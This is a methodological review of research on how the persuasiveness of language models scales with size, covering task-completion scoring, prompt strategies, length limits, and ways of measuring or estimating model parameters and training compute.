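Even when all models have the same post-training and are tested under the same conditions, those conditions can favour some models over others. Researchers give the models instructions and often limit how much they write. Writing 200 words is hard for a model with 70 million parameters, but 200 words may be too few for the information a much larger model could provide. If the advantage from such conditions varies with model size, it changes the slope of the scaling curve.

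### Scoring whether a message does its job

Some messages in the single-message experiment were barely arguments. Those from the smallest model, Pythia-70M, tended to be incoherent and off topic. To measure this kind of failure, Hackenburg and colleagues gave each message one point for each criterion it met:

- It is legible, with mostly correct spelling, punctuation and grammar.
- It is mostly about the assigned issue.
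- It mostly argues for the assigned side.

The total, from 0 to 3, is the message's task completion score. Two of the researchers independently scored 200 messages and agreed on 96.8% of the judgements, and a third resolved the disagreements. GPT-4 matched the resulting scores 96% of the time, so the researchers used it to score all 730 messages, including the ten written by humans. Its agreement was lowest, at 91.5%, on whether a message argued for the correct side. Errors on this point are a problem because a message for the wrong side could move readers in the wrong direction.

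Models with an average task completion score of 2 or less were estimated to have no persuasive effect, and the estimated effect rose steeply between 2.5 and 3. Larger models scored higher, and GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus both scored a full 3. Hackenburg and colleagues also tried to predict persuasiveness from message length, variety of vocabulary, reading difficulty, moral and emotional language, and the amount of pre-training text. Only task completion was a reliable predictor. When they added it to the main regression, the slope for model size shrank towards zero and was no longer statistically significant, while task completion still predicted persuasiveness. They had not preregistered this investigation.

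Differences in competence alone could produce a slope. Suppose a successful message from either of two models moves readers 8 pp, but the larger model always succeeds while the smaller one succeeds only half the time, and its failures have no effect. The larger model then averages 8 pp and the smaller one 4 pp. If they differ tenfold in size, the slope is 4 pp per tenfold increase, although their successful messages are equally persuasive. If the failures instead argued for the wrong side and moved readers 8 pp in that direction, the smaller model would average zero.

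### Why the adjustment does not prove mediation

Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that larger models are more persuasive because they complete the task more reliably. An article from Bocconi University, where co-author Paul Röttger works, states more firmly that the largest models are more persuasive simply because they write legible, on-target messages more often, which the regression does not establish.

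The omitted-variable formula applies to the score as it does to post-training. If *d* is the slope among models with equal scores, *m* is the gain from one more point, and the score rises by *k* points with each tenfold increase in size, a line fitted to size alone has the slope *d* + *m* × *k*. When post-training varies between developers, it adds a bias that a researcher wants to remove, but competence is at least partly a consequence of size, so *m* × *k* is part of what a model gains by being larger.

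Adjusting for the score therefore changes what the slope measures. The unadjusted slope, 2.9 pp per tenfold increase in parameters, measures how much more persuasive larger models were in this test. The adjusted slope compares their persuasiveness with that of smaller models that completed the task equally well. An adjusted slope of zero would not make the unadjusted slope spurious.

The adjusted slope may also be wrong, because the researchers could not randomly assign sizes or scores to models. Suppose a model with 7 billion parameters and one with 70 billion both average 2.9 on task completion. The smaller model probably has some other advantage that makes up for its size, such as better training text. If that text also gives it better facts and arguments, it will be more persuasive than its size would suggest. Comparing models with equal scores would then hide some of the benefit of size,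 and task completion would appear to explain more of that benefit than it does. The researchers warn that their conclusion about mediation "should be held lightly".

Size and task completion are also strongly correlated, which makes their separate effects hard to estimate. If the correlation were 0.8, adding the task completion score to the regression would make the standard error of the slope for size about 1.7 times as large, other things being equal. If the slope is then no longer significant, lost precision may be part of the reason.

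The score may also be a proxy for broader message quality. A model can average 2 because every message fails one criterion, or because a third of its messages are gibberish and the rest are fine. In the second case, it should still have about two-thirds of the normal persuasive effect. The fitted curve puts the effect of a model averaging 2 near zero, so either the failures were spread across most of the messages or the messages that passed were weak too. The score doesn't measure the strength of an argument beyond whether it is legible, on topic and on the right side.

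A more direct test would have each model write many drafts and show readers only those that score 3. The resulting slope would apply to anyone who discards failed drafts, which is easy to do with short messages. The test would not separate the effect of size from that of other differences between models, but it would show whether larger models are more persuasive when basic failures are excluded. If they are not, persuasiveness should level off with size once models are competent enough.

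How often a small model fails also depends on the sampling temperature, which controls how often the model picks less likely words. Hackenburg and colleagues sampled every message at a temperature of 1. A lower temperature might have prevented some of the small models' failures and made the slope shallower, while making little difference to models that already scored 3.

### The eight prompts in the conversation studies

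In the single-message experiment, each model wrote its three messages on a proposal from three slightly different prompts, all plain requests for a persuasive message of about 200 words. The 3.42 pp standard deviation between messages from the same model on the same proposal therefore includes differences due to the wording of the prompts. The prompts were too similar to show whether a different strategy would have suited some models better.

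The conversation studies varied the strategy much more. Hackenburg and colleagues randomly assigned each conversation one of eight prompts. The basic prompt told the model only to be as persuasive as possible. Six others specified an approach:

- presenting facts and evidence (the information prompt)
- drawing out the person's views before arguing, known as deep canvassing
- telling stories
- showing that other people agree
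- appealing to the person's moral values
- using techniques from parliamentary debates

The eighth described all of these approaches and let the model choose.

The information prompt was the most persuasive. On average it added 2.29 percentage points (pp) to the effect of the basic prompt (95% confidence interval 1.84 to 2.75), and the next best added 1.37 pp. Moral reframing and deep canvassing were significantly less persuasive than the basic prompt.

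A gain of 2.29 pp for every model would raise the whole scaling curve without changing its slope. The slope changes only if the gain varies with size. For example, if the information prompt added 1 pp for the smallest models and 3 pp for models 10,000 times larger, the slope with that prompt would be 0.5 pp per tenfold increase steeper than with the basic one. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the information prompt helped GPT-4.5 and the March 2025 version of GPT-4o significantly more than it helped the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The two versions of GPT-4o are thought to be the same size, so post-training can apparently affect how well a model uses a prompt.

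The published slope of 1.59 pp is an average over all eight prompts, including the two that made models less persuasive. Averaging makes the result depend less on any single prompt. It could also lower the scores of models that follow instructions well, if they carry out an unhelpful strategy more faithfully than weaker models do.

### An information prompt with opposite effects

Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested the same information prompt on newer models and found no overall benefit. Their two experiments included 19,145 Prolific participants in total and seven models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The issues were whether to raise the US federal minimum wage to $15 an hour and whether illegal immigrants should be eligible for the lower tuition that state colleges charge residents.

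In the first experiment, in August 2025, every chatbot argued against the higher minimum wage or for the lower tuition. In the second, that November, each argued against whatever view the participant already held. Chen and colleagues randomly assigned participants to a model or a placebo, usually an unrelated video. Participants who talked to a model were also randomly assigned either the information prompt or a plain request to persuade. The conversations had a median of seven turns, and the chatbots almost never refused to argue their side.

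Participants then gave their opinion on a five-point scale, which the researchers reduced to two categories. In the tuition experiment, for example, any support for the policy counted as 1, and opposition or indifference counted as 0. An effect of 0.20 therefore means that the share of people who agreed with the chatbot's position was 20 percentage points higher than in the placebo group. This differs from a 20-point change in average opinion on a 0–100 scale, because the two-category measure counts a move from indifference to mild support but not a move from mild to strong support.

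| Model | Experiment | Plain prompt | Information prompt | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1 | 0.185 | 0.192 | +0.007 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 | 0.164 | 0.182 | +0.018 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1 | 0.171 | 0.127 | −0.044 |
| Grok 4 | 1 | 0.148 | 0.156 | +0.008 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2 | 0.174 | 0.203 | +0.029 |
| Gemini 3 | 2 | 0.159 | 0.136 | −0.023 |
| GPT-5 | 2 | 0.204 | 0.110 | −0.094 |
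| Grok 4 | 2 | 0.104 | 0.137 | +0.033 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that the information prompt makes Claude and Grok more persuasive and GPT much less persuasive. The evidence is stronger for the loss than for the gains. Each estimate in the first experiment has a standard error of about 0.012, so the drop for GPT-4.1 is roughly 2.7 standard errors, while the gains for Claude and Grok are about half of one. The standard errors in the second experiment are larger, between 0.023 and 0.054, because they include differences between issues and between arguing for and against a policy. If the errors for the two prompts were independent, GPT-5's drop would be about 1.9 standard errors. The two prompts probably share much of that variation, which would make the comparison more precise. Chance is also an unlikely explanation because two GPT models lost persuasiveness with the same prompt in two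 experiments.

The conversations suggest a possible reason. Chen and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to rate 4,790 conversations for ten persuasion strategies. With the plain prompt, GPT-5 was unusually likely to urge people to act, for example by signing a petition or calling their representative. Each extra point on the rating for this strategy was associated with 0.38 points more opinion change on the five-point scale. Citing sources and numbers, which the information prompt encourages, had almost no association with opinion change. The information prompt may therefore have replaced an approach that worked for GPT-5 with one that worked less well. But the causation could run the other way, since a chatbot may suggest a petition only after someone has started to agree.

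Chen and colleagues favour differences between models as one possible explanation for the conflict with the conversation studies. Their experiments also used only two issues, both American, whereas most of the British conversations drew on 697. The information prompt did slightly worse than the plain one on tuition in both experiments and slightly better on the minimum wage, but these differences are within the margin of error. An average over hundreds of issues better supports the claim that facts and evidence usually help, though they may not help a particular model on a particular issue.

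### How a prompt can reorder the models

In the second experiment, GPT-5 was the most persuasive of the four models with the plain prompt and the least persuasive with the information prompt. Grok 4 rose from last to second. The developers haven't published the models' sizes, but suppose GPT-5 took ten times as much compute to train as Claude Sonnet 4.5. A line from Claude to GPT-5 would rise by 3 percentage points with the plain prompt and fall by 9.3 with the information prompt. If Claude had taken ten times as much compute instead, both signs would reverse. As with the two versions of GPT-4o, the direction of the slope could depend on a choice unrelated to size.

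The choice of outcome scale can also change how models rank. On the minimum wage in the first experiment, Grok 4 was less persuasive than GPT-4.1 on the full five-point scale but more persuasive on the two-category measure (0.127 versus 0.117).

Researchers can handle prompts in several ways, each of which measures something slightly different. Using a single prompt is simple and cheap, but the resulting curve may apply only to that prompt. Averaging over several prompts describes a model that receives varied instructions. Using the best prompt for each model comes closer to what a determined user could achieve. By that standard, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 are practically tied, at 0.204 and 0.203. Choosing the higher of two noisy estimates tends to exaggerate a model's ability, so researchers should select the prompt with one group of participants and measure its effect with another.

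The best prompt may also depend on whether persuasion means changing attitudes or changing behaviour. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) compared the effects of eight strategies on attitudes and on behaviour such as signing a petition. An information strategy was among the best for changing attitudes and the worst for changing behaviour. The correlation between the two effects was 0.18, but with only eight strategies the true correlation could easily be anywhere from moderately negative to strongly positive. The result for the information strategy is still a reason not to assume that a scaling curve for attitudes also describes behaviour.

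### Counting factual claims

The information prompt makes models write more factual claims, which may be why it usually makes them more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues used GPT-4o to count the checkable claims in about 91,000 conversations from the three British studies, and found 466,769. Two professional fact-checkers also counted the claims in 198 messages, and their counts correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.87. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation with the information prompt and fewer than 10 with other prompts.

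Across the eight prompts, each additional claim was associated with a 0.30 percentage point increase in persuasion (0.23 to 0.38). The number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effects across all experimental conditions, and 75% among the models post-trained by their developers.

The researchers randomly assigned prompts, not claims, so 0.30 pp is not necessarily the effect of adding one claim. A storytelling prompt, for example, changes the tone and structure of a conversation as well as the number of claims. The rate also fits some of their other results poorly. Among the Llama models, choosing replies with a reward model added 1.15 claims per conversation. At 0.30 pp each, those claims would account for a gain of about 0.35 pp, but the actual gain was 2.32 pp. Either most of the gain came from something other than the number of claims, or the claims in the chosen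 replies were unusually persuasive.

A similar calculation suggests that the number of claims can't explain the whole slope for model size. The pooled line rises by about 5.9 pp between Qwen1.5-0.5B and Llama 3.1 405B. At 0.30 pp per claim, the larger model would need to make about 20 more claims per conversation to account for that rise, but the average across the studies was 5.6. A smaller difference would be enough if the first few claims persuade more than later ones, which is possible, but larger models are probably more persuasive for other reasons too.

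### Limiting AI to human length and speed

A randomized limit on length gives stronger evidence than a correlation. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) imposed one in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* because their AI systems wrote far more than the human experts they competed against. Elite competitive debaters wrote about 54 words per reply and took about 95 seconds, while the AI systems wrote 294 words and responded in less than a second.

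In their second study, the researchers randomly assigned some British participants to an AI restricted to roughly the debaters' length and speed. It waited about 92 seconds before each reply, and its instructions asked for short messages. The models followed the word limit only loosely, with some regularly writing too much and others too little. The researchers therefore changed each model's target every day, using

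next target = (*E* − *p* × *M*) / (1 − *p*)

where *E* is the debaters' average length, *p* is the share of the planned conversations already collected, and *M* is the model's average so far. For example, if the goal is 51 words and a model has averaged 60 over the first 40% of conversations, the next target is 45. The final average across models was 55 words.

The restriction reduced the AI's persuasive effect by 4.2 pp (2.8 to 5.5), or about 30% of its usual effect. The number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Conversations had almost the same number of turns (6.4 instead of 6.5), so people had not left earlier. Participants rated the strength of the arguments and how much they had learned noticeably lower, while their ratings for feeling understood and enjoyment fell about half as much.

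A 4.2 pp reduction is large compared with the effect of model size. On the pooled line from the earlier conversation studies, it corresponds to cutting training compute more than 400-fold. The comparison is rough because the studies used different models and issues, but it shows how much a difference in length could distort a curve if larger models also wrote more.

The experiment does not separate length from speed, since the restricted AI was both briefer and slower. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that long, rapid replies may leave people less time to think of counterarguments. The experiment also doesn't show that the loss of claims caused the drop in persuasion. At the earlier rate of 0.30 pp per claim, losing 25 claims would reduce persuasion by 7.5 pp, but the observed drop was 4.2 pp. One possible reason is that later claims in a conversation add less than earlier ones. The restricted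 AI also made more claims per 100 words, roughly 3.4 compared with 1.9 without the restriction, based on average lengths.

When the researchers included both words and claims in a regression, claims were the better predictor of persuasion. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues (2025) found that the AI messages were much longer than the human ones. Word count partly explained the AI's advantage when they tested it alone, but not when they tested it together with other explanations. Both results suggest that length matters mainly because of what models do with the extra space. But like the task completion result, they are only correlations, because the researchers did not randomly assign the number of claims or any of the other features.

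### Should length be the same for every model?

In the single-message experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues kept length nearly constant. They chose GPT-4 Alpaca for post-training partly because it produced messages closest to their 200-word target. Their finding that length didn't predict persuasiveness is therefore weak evidence about what would happen if some models wrote 50 words and others 500.

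Models have more freedom over how much they write in a conversation. The chatbots in Chen and colleagues' first experiment wrote a median of 614 words per conversation, and the mostly newer ones in the second wrote a median of 757, which is 23% more. Comparing the persuasiveness of the two sets of models would therefore include any effect of the extra words.

Whether that effect is a distortion depends on what the curve is meant to measure. If researchers want to know how persuasive larger models are in ordinary use, and those models write more by default, holding length fixed would remove a real advantage. Length is a confound, and should be held fixed, when the question is whether larger models argue better in the same space. That question matters most where the medium limits length, as in a text message or a short advertisement.

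Setting the same length limit for every model is better than adjusting for length afterwards. Adjustment compares small models that happened to write a lot with large models that happened to write little, and these may be unusual in other ways. A limit avoids that problem, but the resulting slope applies only at that limit. Suppose a small model can supply 10 relevant facts and a large one 40. With room for 12, the large model has an advantage of only two facts, while with unlimited space it has an advantage of 30. A tight limit could therefore make the scaling curve look flat even if larger models can supply many more facts. Hackenburg and colleagues note that larger models in their single-message experiment may have persuasive abilities that don't show in 200 words.

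The most informative design would randomly assign both the model and the length limit, for example 50, 200 or 500 words per reply, and fit a separate slope of persuasiveness against model size for each limit. Parallel lines would mean that extra space helps every model equally. If the lines spread apart as size increases, larger models make better use of the space. The researchers would also need to check the length of the replies and correct the length targets, as in the expert study. Otherwise, small models might exceed the limit more often because they follow instructions less well.

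### Time to reason before replying

Many recent models can write out intermediate reasoning before they reply. Parameter count and training compute do not include this computation, because it happens while the model is answering. If the larger models in a study also reason for longer, the estimated slope of persuasiveness against model size will include any benefit from the reasoning.

There is little evidence about how large that benefit is. *Reasoning or Rambling?* (2025) describes experiments with models whose reasoning can be switched on or off, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-32B, but the listeners were also language models, which may change their answers for reasons that would not affect a person. The experiments also varied whether the listener saw the persuader's reasoning, which is useful because showing it makes the message longer.

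No published experiment appears to have randomly varied reasoning time with human participants. The 92-second delay in the expert study slowed the replies to match human typing and did not give the models more time to reason. A suitable test would use one model with reasoning on for some participants and off for others, keep the reasoning hidden, and match the length of the replies. Researchers would have to repeat this test at several model sizes to find out whether reasoning changes the slope.

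## Parameters or training compute as the measure of size

Parameter count and training compute can rank the same models differently, because developers train models of similar size on very different amounts of text. Hackenburg and colleagues plotted persuasiveness against parameters for single messages and against compute for conversations, so comparing the two slopes requires converting one measure to the other. Developers of closed models publish neither number, so researchers have to estimate the size, and errors in those estimates also change the slope.

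### Parameters, tokens and compute

The simplest measure of size is the total number of parameters, but some models use only a fraction of their parameters at a time. In a mixture-of-experts model, many layers contain a set of sub-networks, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. The parameters used to process a given token are called active parameters. In an ordinary, "dense" model, all parameters are active.

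Researchers usually approximate training compute from active parameters and training tokens:

*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

Here *N* is the number of active parameters and *D* is the number of pre-training tokens. To make its prediction for each token, the model uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition. Computing how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as many operations, for a total of about six per parameter per token.

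Hackenburg and colleagues list parameters, tokens and compute for the open models in their conversation studies, and all but one of the compute figures match this formula. They list 4 trillion tokens for Qwen1.5-110B-chat, but its compute figure implies 3 trillion. The difference changes their fitted line's prediction by only 0.2 pp.

The size gap between Qwen1.5-72B and Llama 3.1 8B is much larger in parameters than in training compute. Qwen has nine times as many parameters, but Llama was trained on five times as many tokens (15 trillion versus 3 trillion). Estimating compute as 6 × parameters × tokens gives 1.296 × 10²⁴ FLOPs for Qwen and 0.72 × 10²⁴ for Llama, a ratio of only 1.8. On a logarithmic axis, the two models are 0.95 orders of magnitude apart in parameters and 0.26 apart in compute.

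A mixture-of-experts model can rank very differently by total parameters, active parameters and training compute. Suppose a developer trains a model with 600 billion total and 40 billion active parameters on 15 trillion tokens. It is larger than Llama 3.1 405B by total parameters but close to Qwen1.5-32B by active parameters. Its training compute is 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOPs, which is between that of Qwen1.5-72B and Llama 3.1 70B. At the single-message experiment's slope of 2.9 pp per tenfold increase in parameters, using total instead of active parameters raises the model's predicted persuasive effect by 3.4 pp.

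### Which measure predicts persuasion better?

Fitting a straight line to persuasiveness against log compute assumes that a tenfold increase in training tokens raises persuasiveness as much as a tenfold increase in parameters, because log compute is the sum of log parameters and log tokens, plus a constant. Fitting against parameters alone assumes that tokens have no separate effect.

Llama 3.1 8B offers a rough test because it was trained on far more text for its size than the Qwen models were. The table compares it with three chat-tuned Qwen models from the first conversation study.

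| Model | Parameters (billions) | Tokens (trillions) | Compute (10²⁴ FLOPs) | Persuasive effect (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-7B | 7 | 4 | 0.17 | 5.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 | 15 | 0.72 | about 5.2 |
| Qwen1.5-32B | 32 | 4 | 0.77 | about 7.3 |
| Qwen1.5-72B | 72 | 3 | 1.30 | 6.3 |

Llama took more than four times as much training compute as Qwen1.5-7B and was no more persuasive. It took almost the same compute as Qwen1.5-32B and was about 2 percentage points (pp) less persuasive. Both comparisons favour parameters as the measure of size, but the comparison with Qwen1.5-72B favours compute. Within the Qwen family, persuasiveness rises by about 2.7 pp per tenfold increase in size. At that rate, the gap between Llama and Qwen1.5-72B should be 2.6 pp if parameters are what matters and 0.7 pp if compute is. The actual gap is about 1.1 pp.

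This evidence is thin because all three comparisons involve the same Llama model, so one unlucky estimate for it would affect them all. Differences between pairs of models also have standard errors of perhaps 0.8 percentage points. Llama may also have responded less well to the researchers' chat-tuning, for reasons unrelated to tokens.

Fitting separate slopes for parameters and tokens wouldn't isolate the effect of tokens in these models. The Qwen models were all trained on between 2.4 and 4 trillion tokens and the Llama models on about 15 trillion, so the token slope would mostly measure the difference between the two families. In the single-message experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues found the number of pre-training tokens far less predictive of persuasiveness than the number of parameters. That result has the same limitation, since most of the variation in tokens was between families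 that also differed in other ways.

### Converting one slope into the other

The slope in the single-message experiment is 1.26 pp per unit of the natural logarithm of parameter count, or 2.9 pp per tenfold increase in parameters. Converting this to a slope per tenfold increase in compute requires knowing how the number of training tokens grows with parameter count.

A common rule of thumb for making good use of a fixed amount of compute is to increase parameters and training tokens in equal proportion. Under this rule, ten times the parameters takes a hundred times the compute, so the gain of 2.9 percentage points (pp) per tenfold increase in parameters becomes 1.45 pp per tenfold increase in compute. If every model trains on the same number of tokens, compute grows only tenfold and the gain per tenfold increase in compute remains 2.9 pp.

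Real sets of models are often in between. Among the ten chat-tuned models in the first conversation study, parameters increase 5.6-fold (0.75 orders of magnitude) on average for each tenfold increase in compute. If persuasiveness depended only on parameters, with the slope from the single-message experiment, a line fitted to persuasiveness against compute for these ten models would rise by 2.2 percentage points per tenfold increase in compute.

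| Tokens | Growth in parameters per tenfold compute | Converted slope (pp per tenfold compute) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same for every model | 10-fold | 2.9 | 1.5 to 4.3 |
| As in the ten chat-tuned models | 5.6-fold | 2.2 | 1.1 to 3.2 |
| In proportion to parameters | 3.2-fold | 1.45 | 0.75 to 2.15 |

The last row is close to the pooled slope of 1.59 pp from the conversation studies. This may well be a coincidence, so it doesn't establish that persuasiveness rises with compute at the same rate in both formats. Hackenburg and colleagues chose model families whose members mostly had the same or similar amounts of training text. The first row is the better conversion for such families, and its 2.9 pp is nearly twice the pooled slope.

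The formats could also have different slopes that happen to look alike after conversion. A 200-word message limits how many facts a model can use, which might flatten the slope. The incoherent messages from the smallest models might steepen it. The intervals in the table are wide enough that single messages could gain either more or less from compute than conversations do. Researchers would need to test the same models on the same issues in both formats to compare them properly.

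### Two meanings of "effective compute"

The horizontal axis in the conversation studies is labeled "effective pre-training compute". Hackenburg and colleagues define this as the total FLOPs used to pre-train a model, so for open models it is simply the result of the formula 6 × *N* × *D*.

Other authors use "effective compute" to mean compute adjusted for the quality of the training method. Suppose two developers each spend 10²⁵ FLOPs, but one uses a method that needs only a third of the compute to reach the same performance. That developer's model has an effective compute of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOPs relative to the less efficient method. Vladimir Nesov uses the term this way in *backslashN's Shortform*, a discussion started by backslashN (2026) on the forum LessWrong, and estimates that training improvements from 2026 give about three times as much effective compute.

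The two models in this example have the same position on the unadjusted axis but are 0.48 orders of magnitude apart on the adjusted one, which corresponds to about 0.8 pp on the pooled line. If larger models also tend to have better training methods, the unadjusted slope includes the benefit of those methods, while an adjusted axis spreads the same gain over a longer distance and gives a shallower slope. A new curve is therefore directly comparable with the 1.59 pp estimate only if both define the axis the same way.

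### What pre-training compute leaves out

Pre-training compute excludes reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and training reinforces the attempts that score well. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes this as the stage that teaches Anthropic's models skills such as solving science problems, writing code and being helpful. Two models with identical pre-training can differ greatly in these skills.

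Adding the missing FLOPs to the total would not solve the problem. In *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies*, the research organisation Epoch AI estimates that the reasoning training of OpenAI's o1-high probably took less than 10% of the compute used to pre-train GPT-4o. Adding 10% moves a model by 0.04 orders of magnitude, or less than 0.1 pp on the pooled line. But a single total counts all FLOPs equally, and Epoch AI argues that each FLOP of reasoning training improved the model far more than another FLOP of pre-training would have. The distortion could grow, because reasoning-training compute was growing about tenfold every three to five months at the time, compared with four- to fivefold a year for pre-training.

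In distillation, a smaller model learns from the output of a larger one. The smaller model's compute total also omits the compute used to train the larger model, even though it contributed to the result. A mild form of this occurred in the single-message experiment, where all 22 open models learned to follow instructions from answers written by GPT-4. Because every open model was trained on the same answers, this should affect the slope less than if only some had been. If developers distilled mainly their small models, those models would look unusually persuasive for their compute, which would flatten the curve.

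Parameter counts and training compute also leave out computation at the time of use, including reasoning and drafting several replies for a reward model to choose from. Hackenburg and colleagues avoided the problem of multiple drafts by leaving their reward-model conditions out of the scaling curve. Reasoning is harder to exclude with commercial systems, some of which come in a more expensive version that uses more computation per answer.

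### Estimating the size of closed models

Hackenburg and colleagues assumed 300 billion parameters for both GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, a conservative lower bound given unconfirmed reports that both models exceed 1 trillion. Both figures could fit the same model if it uses a mixture-of-experts design and the reports give its total parameter count, because its active parameter count would be lower.

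The association with size held when the researchers assumed larger parameter counts for the two commercial models, but the slope depends somewhat on those counts. If both models started exactly on the original line, raising their assumed size from 300 billion to 1 trillion parameters would lower the slope of an unweighted line through all 24 models from 2.9 to about 2.6 pp per tenfold increase in size. Raising it to 2 trillion would lower the slope to about 2.5 pp, a reduction of about a seventh.

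In the conversation studies, most of the compute figures for closed models come from Epoch AI. For GPT-4.5, Hackenburg and colleagues instead multiplied Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOPs, by ten, because industry insiders had suggested that GPT-4.5 took about ten times as much compute. Any error in the GPT-4 estimate therefore carries over to the GPT-4.5 figure.

The 6 × *N* × *D* formula can reveal inconsistent estimates. Hackenburg and colleagues list GPT-3.5-turbo at about 20 billion parameters and 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOPs. Together, those figures imply more than 21 trillion training tokens, well above the 15.6 trillion listed for the much newer Llama 3.1 405B, so the parameter count, the compute estimate or both are probably wrong. A model with 20 billion parameters trained on 2 trillion tokens would have used less than a tenth of the listed compute.

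Anthropic's disclosures suggest that outsiders' estimates can consistently overstate training compute. Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, writes that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ FLOPs to train, and that public estimates have typically been too high. Sam McCandlish, another co-founder, also said that outsiders generally overestimate the figure, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026). The total reportedly includes reinforcement learning, so pre-training alone took even less. In March 2025, Anthropic had also corrected the writer Ethan Mollick, telling him that Claude Sonnet 3.7 would not count as a 10²⁶ FLOP model (Willison, 2025).

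Nesov's estimate for the Claude Opus 4 models shows how such errors arise. Nesov first guessed 3 × 10²⁶ FLOPs, assuming about 50,000 H100 chips doing 8-bit arithmetic. After Anthropic's statement, Nesov thought 25,000 chips and 16-bit arithmetic were more likely. H100s perform about half as many 16-bit operations per second as 8-bit ones, so the two changes reduce the estimate by a factor of four. That is 0.6 orders of magnitude, or almost 1 pp on the pooled line.

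Anthropic's statement shows that a well-informed outsider's estimate can realistically be off by a factor of four. That doesn't mean the estimates for OpenAI's or xAI's models are too high, and none of these Claude models were in the conversation studies.

### Inferring size from what a model knows

Another approach estimates a model's parameter count from its factual knowledge, without assumptions about hardware. Research on memorisation suggests that a language model can store roughly 2 to 4 bits of factual knowledge per parameter, so a model that knows more obscure facts must have more parameters. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) uses this relationship to estimate model size from answers to 1,400 questions at seven levels of obscurity, on topics such as the founding years of little-known institutions and the work of rarely cited computer scientists.

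Li tested 93 open models with known sizes, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. Accuracy rose by about 16 percentage points with each tenfold increase in parameters, and the fitted line explained 91% of the variation. To estimate the size of a closed model, Li finds the point on this line that matches the model's accuracy. When Li left out each open model in turn and predicted its size from the others, 72% of the predictions were within a factor of two and 86% within a factor of three. The 90% prediction interval extends a factor of about 3.2 in each direction.

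*Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, a critical post on LessWrong, examined the first version of Li's paper, which estimated GPT-5.5 at 9.7 trillion parameters. Li subtracted points for wrong answers, but the code raised negative scores to zero at each level of difficulty, although the paper stated that it didn't. This raised the scores of small models, which guess wrongly more often, and inflated the size estimates for the largest models. The critics also flagged 131 questions as ambiguous or incorrect, many of them about researchers who share a name. Correcting both problems lowered the estimate for GPT-5.5 to about 1.5 trillion parameters. The critics presented this figure as a sign that the method was unstable, not as a reliable estimate.

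Li later removed 89 ambiguous questions and dropped the penalty for wrong answers, so the treatment of negative scores no longer matters. The revised estimate for GPT-5.5 is 4.7 trillion parameters, with an interval from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. The three estimates for this model differ by a factor of more than six, which corresponds to a 2.3 pp difference in persuasion at the slope from the single-message experiment. That is too imprecise for ranking two leading models by size, but the method is still useful for rough estimates because the basic relationship between factual recall and parameters held up in the critics' tests.

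Post-training also affects the answers. A model that often declines to answer scores lower and therefore looks smaller. Li's estimates for Claude Opus without extended reasoning fall from about 1.3 trillion parameters for version 4.6 to 236 billion for version 4.8, which Li attributes to more frequent refusals. If cautious models are also less persuasive, the less persuasive models will look smaller than they are, and the scaling curve will look too steep.

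Li also compared total and active parameters in 41 mixture-of-experts models. Total parameters explained 67% of the variation in factual recall, compared with 41% for active parameters. As the critics point out, part of this gap arises because the active counts cover a narrow range. The typical prediction error was only slightly larger for active parameters. Persuasive models tend to make many factual claims, so total parameters might be the better measure of size for studying persuasion in conversations. No one appears to have tested this with human participants.

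*Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) uses a related method based on how well a model has memorised well-known texts. The method gives lower bounds on parameter counts and includes a test of which of two models is larger. A lower bound is a useful check on the size assumed for a model in a scaling curve, but using it as the size itself could place the largest models too far to the left on the size axis.

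### How random errors flatten the slope

Purely random errors in size do not cancel out. They make the estimated slope too shallow on average, an effect known as attenuation. Suppose each estimated log size equals the true log size plus a random error that is unrelated to both the true size and the model's persuasiveness. In a large sample, the fitted slope is then

estimated slope = *b* × *σ*ₓ² / (*σ*ₓ² + *σ*ᵤ²)

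where *b* is the true slope, *σ*ₓ is the standard deviation of the true log sizes and *σ*ᵤ is the standard deviation of the errors. The errors spread the points out horizontally without changing their heights. Some models at the far right of the plot are there only because someone overestimated their size, and their persuasive effects are lower than those of models that really are that large.

How much the errors matter depends on how large they are relative to the range of model sizes. A typical error of a factor of two corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.30 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, and a factor of three corresponds to 0.48. The table assumes a true slope of 1.6 pp and compares a wide spread of sizes, similar to that in the conversation studies, with a narrow one that might describe a set of recent commercial models.

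| Typical error in size | Estimated slope, wide spread (*σ*ₓ = 1.3) | Estimated slope, narrow spread (*σ*ₓ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.60 | 1.60 |
| Factor of two | 1.52 | 1.17 |
| Factor of three | 1.41 | 0.84 |

Li's prediction interval implies a typical error of about a factor of two. An error of that size would lower the estimated slope by about a quarter if the models span a narrow range of sizes, but would hardly change it if the range is wide.

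Attenuation is probably small in the conversation studies. The sizes of the open models are known, and even if every size had a typical error of a factor of three, correcting for it would raise the pooled slope only from 1.59 to about 1.8 pp. Attenuation also can't explain the low slope among developer post-trained models, which the same correction would raise from 0.32 to about 0.5 pp. To reduce a true slope of 1.83 to 0.32, the errors would have to be about twice as large as the real differences in log size between these models.

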